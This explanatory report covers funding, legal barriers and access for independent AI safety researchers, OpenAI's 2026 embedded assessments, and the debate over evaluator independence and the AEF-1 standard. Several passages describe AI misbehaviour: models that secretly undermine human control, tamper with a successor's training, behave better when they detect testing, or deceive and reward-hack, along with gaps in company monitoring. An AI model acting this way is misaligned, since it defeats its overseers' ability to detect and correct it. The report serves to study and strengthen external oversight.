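Companies more often give credits for their own services. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*, applicants needed little more than a one-page summary and CVs, and the company planned to review proposals within a week of the 25 September deadline. That call has closed, but according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, it has separately offered research credits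 starting at $5,000.

The maximum award of Tinker credits is worth more than twice the Nairobi budget but would cover very little of it. The credits can't pay for rent, annotators, or access to Claude, GPT or Gemini. At most, they could replace the part of the model-access budget spent on open-weight models.

To make full use of the credits, the researcher would have to change the question, for example by retraining an open-weight model on Swahili conversations and testing whether its reliability improved. That could be a good study, but it would not test the commercial agents that Kenyans already use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) also suggests topics that suit the company's product, such as safeguards that survive retraining and the side effects of training a model on a narrow task. The company says the list is not exhaustive, but a researcher with free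 training credits and no other money will probably choose a project that involves training.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) also sets conditions on the credits. Unused credits expire after 12 months. Grantees keep ownership of their research but must let the company use it for any legal purpose, including to train its models. They also need written approval before publishing anything that mentions the company or builds on materials it supplied, which would probably include any paper on models trained with Tinker. The company might never refuse, but a researcher who finds something embarrassing about its models should not need its permission to publish.

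A researcher without an institution can accept the credits more easily than an academic can, because the company won't pay university overheads. An academic must get the university to waive them, find the money elsewhere or turn the credits down.

Access to donated compute can also depend on location. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised compute worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents, but only in the UK.

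### Receiving money from abroad

BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. The same list applies to its larger grants for people moving into the field full-time, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. A researcher in Jodhpur with the same plan and budget couldn't use the fastest option in the table.

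BlueDot doesn't explain why India is on the list, but Indian law is a plausible reason. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, anyone running a cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme must register with the government, or get its permission for a particular grant, before accepting foreign donations. A new nonprofit usually has to wait three years to register. Payment for services in the ordinary course of business does not count as a donation, so a foreign organisation might be able to hire the researcher as a contractor. An Indian lawyer would need to confirm whether a research grant could take that form.

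Many funders prefer to pay organisations rather than individuals, partly for legal reasons. In *Closing the LTFF*, an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund writes that some of the most exciting grants were legally complex, including those to individuals and for-profit companies. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for the fund's parent charity, so the manager began to avoid some of them. The manager considers this a reasonable choice by the charity.

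A fiscal sponsor can solve the funder's side of the problem. It is a registered organisation that receives a grant for people who don't have an organisation of their own, keeps the accounts and pays the project's costs, often for a percentage of the grant. Manifund did this for the grantmaking.ai round, according to *Find funding fast*. An earlier round used Hack Club Bank, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Lightcone Commons has a nonprofit for charitable donations and a separate company that signs contracts with individuals and businesses.

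But a foreign sponsor doesn't change the law where the researcher lives. An Indian sponsor wouldn't solve the problem either, because since 2020 Indian law has barred organisations from passing foreign donations on to others. A registered organisation would probably have to employ the researcher and run the project itself.

Other funders exclude people because of where they live or because they have no institution. The training-data company Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research, but applicants must live in the United States or the UK, and the money goes to their institution. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) required a UK base and a host organisation.

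With fellowships, the problem is moving people rather than money. MATS helps fellows get a J-1, the US visa for exchange visitors, but makes offers only about two months before the program starts. It doesn't allow J-1 holders to participate part-time in the United States, which rules out those who have to keep another job. The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* gives London as a fallback for people who can't get a US visa, but a Kenyan would need a visa there too. MATS allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates.

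### Permission to test

An independent tester has little legal protection. Longpre and Appel are concerned that companies' terms of service could forbid ordinary evaluation, and this applies mildly to the Nairobi project. Asking an agent to fill in forms through a paid API is normal use, but checking whether it would help forge a birth certificate in Swahili looks like abuse, and the provider might suspend the account halfway through the study. A university researcher can ask the institution's lawyers to intervene, while an individual may only be able to submit a customer-support form.

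The safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose would protect the researcher from the AI company but not from the owner of a website that the agent visits. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 makes unauthorised access to a computer system a crime, and an agent that makes mistakes on a real government site could also damage someone's records. The mock website avoids both problems for $800. For the forgery tests, the researcher could ask the provider for written permission or use an open-weight model.

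Donated compute can add to a researcher's legal risk. Under Thinking Machines Lab's terms, grantees must cover the company's costs if someone sues it over their research, and the company limits its own liability to $100. A university could insure itself against such a claim, but an individual might have to pay personally.

### What becomes of grantees and fellows

MATS has published the most figures. It has trained 446 fellows and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded startups in the field.

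Those figures are hard to check. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found a similar result in a survey, with 78% of respondents working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Only 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them on pre-training at Anthropic, according to MATS. A later survey had 123 responses, but according to *Where do MATS alumni go?* they came mostly from engaged and successful alumni.

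Even a perfect survey would not show how much the fellowship contributed, because MATS chooses people who are already talented and committed, and many of them might have found safety jobs anyway.

The evidence on small grants consists mostly of success stories. Manifund's favourite is Timaeus, which received $143,000 from regrantors in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, an organisation that won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of its entire regranting programme. This calculation measures how well Timaeus attracted later funders, not how much safer it made AI. Manifund also picked the example from more than 300 grants, so it is weak evidence about the typical grant.

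The grantmaking.ai round could allow a better estimate of what grants achieve. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects received none. Comparing the share of projects in each group that had published results after two years would give a rough idea of the grants' effect. It would probably overstate that effect somewhat, since reviewers presumably funded the projects they liked best.

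The closest precedent for the Nairobi project is encouraging. In January 2024 a regrantor gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, or roughly $53 per question. The resulting benchmark, WMDP, became a standard test for methods that make models forget such knowledge. Each Swahili task would cost about $30 to write and check at the assumed wage.

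## OpenAI's four outside assessors: access to a frontier developer

Only the developer can let outsiders test a model that is still being trained, so a grant would not be enough to get access for the researcher in Nairobi or for better-funded groups. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company. Within three weeks, one of them had publicly complained that it had received less access than it expected.

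### What tests before release miss

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access OpenAI had given any of them was between two and three weeks. Although the access was short, some evaluators used versions without safety filters or training to refuse requests, and some received early checkpoints of GPT-5. But good experiments take time to design, and Apollo Research declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

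More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do after an alarm. Testing the model alone cannot reveal a gap in the monitoring. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

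The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so a test of the final model would have come too late to prevent it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

METR had already tried a partial remedy in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

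### The pledges of September 2026

In September, after details of the break-in had become public, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman similarly promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. That month's White House Accord also provided for independent audits.

By July 2025 Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). This is a small precedent, because admitting one trusted researcher is much easier than admitting several organisations, but it shows that a frontier developer can give an outsider that level of access.

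OpenAI published its expectations for outside assessors on 22 September, listing four areas to test and seven principles. One principle gave the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because it lets a company fix a vulnerability before criminals learn about it. Without a firm time limit, though, the delay also lets the company decide when the problems become public.

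That week, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how anyone could ensure that the promised access would produce useful results. A company can admit evaluators and still choose which models, records and employees they see. If evaluators see 1,000 transcripts of a model behaving well, a reader needs to know whether they or the company chose the transcripts.

In October, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff could work with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*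 (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company defended the dismissals both publicly and in an internal memo.

The three researchers gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent organisations, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Two of them had close links to future assessors. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo.

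The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, they matter for embedded evaluation, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to tell outsiders will probably say less.

### What OpenAI agreed with each assessor

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the work will focus first on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, the stages that pre-release tests tend to miss.

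| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, compute |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
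| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, safety documents, compute |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which Goodfire studies with its own software |

**Apollo Research** is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that demanding tests do not provoke this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

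OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It has to establish the fact independently, for example from the system's records, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule guards against publishing an engineer's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if Apollo has no access to a record of the event.

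**METR** will examine a training run chosen by OpenAI for misbehaviour that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within the run. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, following an earlier joint exercise.

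Of the four assessors, **Transluce** has the most fully described terms, which it set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access as the work proceeds and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

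Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside the company, but it can't publish results about such models. The committee will receive the full version of the report. Other researchers may be able to repeat some of the published tests, since those will concern models already on the market. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

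**Goodfire** will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as it progresses. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company, but its assignment is still closer to consulting than to an audit. All four assessors are second-party evaluators by Longpre and Appel's definition, because each works under an agreement with OpenAI.

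Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only compute, equipment and workspace. As a general policy, OpenAI offers outside assessors payment or credits that do not depend on the results, and some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

At $300,000 per researcher per year, the figure assumed earlier for FAR.AI, Apollo's team would cost $600,000 for four months, about the size of an average Alignment Project grant. A philanthropist could easily pay for several such teams, but they would still need OpenAI to give them access.

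### How far this is from an employee's access

The new terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and classed both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential. A reader of an assessor's report might never have learned what the company had withheld. Apollo and Transluce can now describe the conditions they worked under, and Transluce will do so using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions. The visits are also longer, and even Transluce's six weeks exceed the 20 working days in the European Union's code.

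The assessors have less access than OpenAI's employees, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

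This restriction may matter more than the limits on documents. Evaluators can request a record only if they know it might exist, and the person who could tell them may be a junior engineer. An employee worried about a training run might also be reluctant to tell an outsider through a process the employer supervises. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet approved, and that they can use a set process to get official statements about what they learn informally. It said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

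Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its promises under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible but noted that the company had not mentioned Altman's stronger commitment, which he saw as a sign of retreat. According to the same article, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

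OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some of the limits. Its own employees presumably can't see everything either, and a visitor from an organisation that also works with Anthropic could carry secrets to a competitor, even by accident. Vetting people and keeping the work on company devices address that risk. Controlling whom a vetted assessor talks to is harder to justify, since the assessor has already accepted confidentiality and OpenAI can review the report before publication.

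### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what the pilot covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

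The announcement supports Apollo on one point. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, along with records of flagged behaviour. One part of one model's training would be less than that. But OpenAI had promised only "selected" models, so it could choose which ones to share, and Mark Chen's reference to "initial access" may mean it planned to add more later.

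With data from one part of one model's training, Apollo could perhaps say whether that part rewarded the wrong behaviour, but it could say little about whether models had misbehaved during internal use. Nightingale, also a nonprofit, wrote in a memo that the access offered was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. Apollo had already said that the pilot's original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

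Apollo's main leverage was its right to discuss its working conditions. Under the 2025 contract terms, it might have had to stay silent or withdraw without explanation. But it could not compel OpenAI to provide more, and talks were continuing on 5 December. Faisal notes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight partly by arguing that the industry can host outside organisations like Apollo. That argument will be less convincing if the host company can narrow an inspection after announcing it.

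### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The public may not see the evidence even when assessors have good access. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. NPR reported that the finding worried people in the field because it suggested that leading companies might be approaching the point where AI builds more powerful AI on its own.

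Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work. This is plausible, since a detailed account of which research tasks AI now does well, and how much time it saves, would be useful to any competitor. But the public cannot judge whether every redaction was necessary.

Despite the redactions, readers can learn that an outside group that saw the evidence believes progress at Anthropic has sped up considerably, and that Anthropic did not stop it from saying so. METR also criticised the company, saying its August risk report had understated the acceleration. This makes it less likely that the redactions simply removed bad news.

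The figure of "about twice as fast" deserves less confidence. Without the evidence, other researchers can't check METR's calculation, try different assumptions or tell how much the estimate depends on a few internal measurements. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't mean all of Anthropic's research has doubled in speed.

On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so the announcement fits METR's general picture but does not confirm its estimate. A stronger check would be for a second evaluator or a government institute to read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports that estimate.

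### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even a well-supported finding makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November, looked for public evidence that companies do. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in these reports:

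| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Only 25 of the significant-risk findings had a qualifying company response, while the other 86% had none. To qualify, a response had to be a specific, documented measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to explicitly credit the outside finding. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

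These figures measure public accountability better than they measure what companies fixed. A developer would count as having made no response if it quietly repaired a fault after reading an outside report, or if it announced a new safeguard without naming the people who prompted it. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep some repairs quiet, because describing one may help attackers look for similar weaknesses. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be well below 86%.

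Some responses are known in detail, such as Google's work on Gemini after FAR.AI's tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, outside assessors reviewed how it estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed its method in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The review concerned a testing method rather than a safeguard, but it shows that a company can answer its reviewers point by point without revealing much secret information.

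Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, company responses, fixes and follow-up would make developers respond more consistently. OpenAI's agreements deal mainly with access. Transluce can take disputes about its working conditions to a board committee, which will also see its full findings, but neither arrangement obliges OpenAI to act on those findings.

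OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. Assessors could use that time to list each problem they had reported, what the company changed and whether they had tested the change. Readers would then have the record that Casper and colleagues usually could not find. An assessor who leaves after six weeks may not be there to test the changes, which is a reason for return visits.

### Who is left out

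Embedded evaluation favours established organisations. Apollo and METR had both worked with OpenAI before. Even for Apollo, six people are about a third of its estimated staff in January. A group of three would have to stop all its other work to do this, and would struggle to work without a fee, as Transluce did, unless a donor covered its salaries.

Universities can spare people more easily, but the terms suit them badly. A PhD student or a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year grant will soon be looking for a job and needs publications, so spending four months on a report whose main evidence the company may redact is a serious risk. Other scientists also can't reproduce work on an unreleased model. Universities may be better placed to study models OpenAI has already released, or to develop methods for embedded teams to use inside the company.

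Distance is a further obstacle for researchers in India, Kenya or Brazil because the assessors work on site. These researchers may need a visa and months away from home as well as the company's approval. Remote access could help, but developers have security reasons to keep their most sensitive material on their own premises.

The choice of assessors also affects which problems get attention. All four are studying alignment, training or monitoring, and none of the announced assignments concerns how OpenAI's models treat people who write in Swahili or whether the models discriminate by caste. Outsiders can test some of this through an API, but they can't test whether the company's internal monitors work as well in Hindi as in English. OpenAI could let an embedded team bring in a vetted specialist for a few days to answer a question like that, which would cost far less than hosting another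 organisation for months.

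## The AEF-1 standard and the dispute over who pays evaluators

OpenAI picked its four assessors and set most of the terms they work under. Transluce, one of the four, will report on those terms using AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own profession. Critics say AEF-1 overlooks some of the most important ties, and that evaluators who depend on money from AI investors aren't independent, whatever standard they follow.

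### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that test AI systems or work on how others should test them. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Other members include METR, the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and Guidelight, which works on AI standards.

The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025 under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. The dispute is mostly about three of its provisions:

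- **Section 2.2** requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Section 2.3** requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Section 2.4** requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions ask about equity stakes and about staff who also work for the developer.

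Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic, published 16 days apart, show why readers also need to know about access and transparency. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. For the second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators had extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had much better access for the second review but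 showed readers less of its evidence, and outsiders know this only because METR disclosed its terms.

Evaluators report against AEF-1 by answering a checklist of short questions and publishing the answers with their results, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. Evaluators write the answers themselves, and AI evaluation does not yet have an accreditation body to check them, as older professions do. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that someone outside the relationship has to confirm an evaluator's independence.

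### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter setting out what that should mean. More than 100 people had signed it by publication, and the number later passed 200. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Humane Intelligence, whose organisations would gain from more demand for evaluations.

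Under the letter's conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings, but the letter allows a developer to pay a fee that stays the same whatever the evaluator finds. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control of their reports.

Under the letter's other proposals, a developer could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could speak directly to the company's board and privately to its staff. They would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report. They would have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, which is more than OpenAI gave its assessors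 two months later.

The condition on other business could exclude some evaluators that developers have already chosen, such as Goodfire, whose work for OpenAI resembles consulting. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its own evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Accenture is a large consulting company that helps clients adopt AI. To meet the letter's condition, it would have to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic.

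### The case that the evaluators are not independent

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026) that the whole network is too close to the industry to be independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up and support evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

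This argument applies even if nobody lies. Suppose a foundation's wealth consists largely of shares in an AI company, and it can support either an evaluator that gets on well with developers and publishes measured criticism, or one that thinks the company should stop training models. If the foundation supports the first, that evaluator will grow and the second may close, even though both reported honestly and the foundation never asked either to change its findings.

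Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with money from oil investors paid for the inspectors. He also criticizes METR using its own conflict policy. Under that policy, staff are to imagine publishing every tie in full and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many people would.

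*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a more specific case in September. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no cash from the companies for its work but accepts free tokens for using their models, which Gyges thinks would be worth many millions of dollars if METR could sell them. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has only about 35 employees to examine a company with thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

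Some links in this chain are better supported than others. METR clearly depends on Anthropic for access, because the company could withdraw it at any time. The RAND money is much weaker evidence. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected it to reach METR, but admits this is impossible to prove. Neither critic identifies a finding that an evaluator softened to please a donor.

It's also unclear which way the donors' money would bias the work. Much of this philanthropy comes from people who own AI shares but also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their shares give them a reason to want reassuring reports, while their fears could lead them to favour evaluators who find alarming behaviour.

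Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure and how it looks matter more than any individual's intentions. This is a fair point about legitimacy, because a public assessment has little use if the public doesn't believe it. But readers can't work out from appearances which reports are wrong.

### Checking AEF-1 for gaps

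Bak-Coleman turned to the text of AEF-1 on 3 December. He complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard runs to about 19 pages and cites 39 references, nearly all about AI, but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. A widely used policy for medical journals takes about a page.

His clearest example is the checklist's question about whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left OpenAI last month or will join it next month could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

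The wording leaves that gap, although section 2.4 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. A careful evaluator would disclose a job offer under that duty, but a careless or self-interested one could decide it wasn't relevant. Two more questions would largely close the gap, one about work for the developer in the past four years and one about any discussion of a job since the evaluation began.

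According to Bak-Coleman, who cites disclosures in METR's own report, one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. If he has read the disclosures correctly, that answer was accurate and METR told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't capture them. Readers would still want to know why the evaluator stayed on the project. He also describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. This case better illustrates what the checklist misses because, by his account, that report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

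Another alleged gap is that the standard allows a competitor to control an evaluator. Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation but doesn't mention its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it but could still carry out the evaluation. Two American heart-medicine associations have a stricter rule, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker may discuss a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

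Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and had Anthropic among its investors in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether it still holds the shares. The example therefore shows a tie that Goodfire should disclose, but it doesn't show a breach of independence.

AEF-1 is also weak on personal relationships and donors. It addresses shares owned by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but Bak-Coleman considers it too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues. He also says it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Section 2.2 wouldn't cover these stakes, because a donor who owns shares in Anthropic is not the company itself. The general duty in section 2.4 might, but only if the evaluator thought the donor's investments were relevant,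 as they clearly are when an organisation gets most of its money from one such donor.

The hardest problem is that every evaluator would like the developer to invite it back. Disclosure does little to help, because all embedded evaluators would disclose the same thing. The letter's ban on payment that depends on findings doesn't solve the problem either, because an evaluator on a flat fee, or no fee, could still lose the next assignment over a harsh report. No conflict policy can remove that incentive as long as the developer chooses its evaluators.

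### What the evaluators answer

METR and Transluce have published funding policies. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR says it uses free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped providing them, METR would have to buy tokens or do less research and engineering.

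Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, holds no equity in AI developers, and bars people from evaluating a company if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it.

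So Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, got almost a third of its revenue from employees of OpenAI's main rival. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose such funding with its results, and publishing the percentages makes this kind of criticism possible. But the policy counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. The 38% would exclude a former employee who still owned shares, or an outside investor such as Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn. Adding a figure for donors with large stakes in AI companies would answer much of Bak-Coleman's complaint.

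Evaluators can also point to critical findings. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. METR published the November review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

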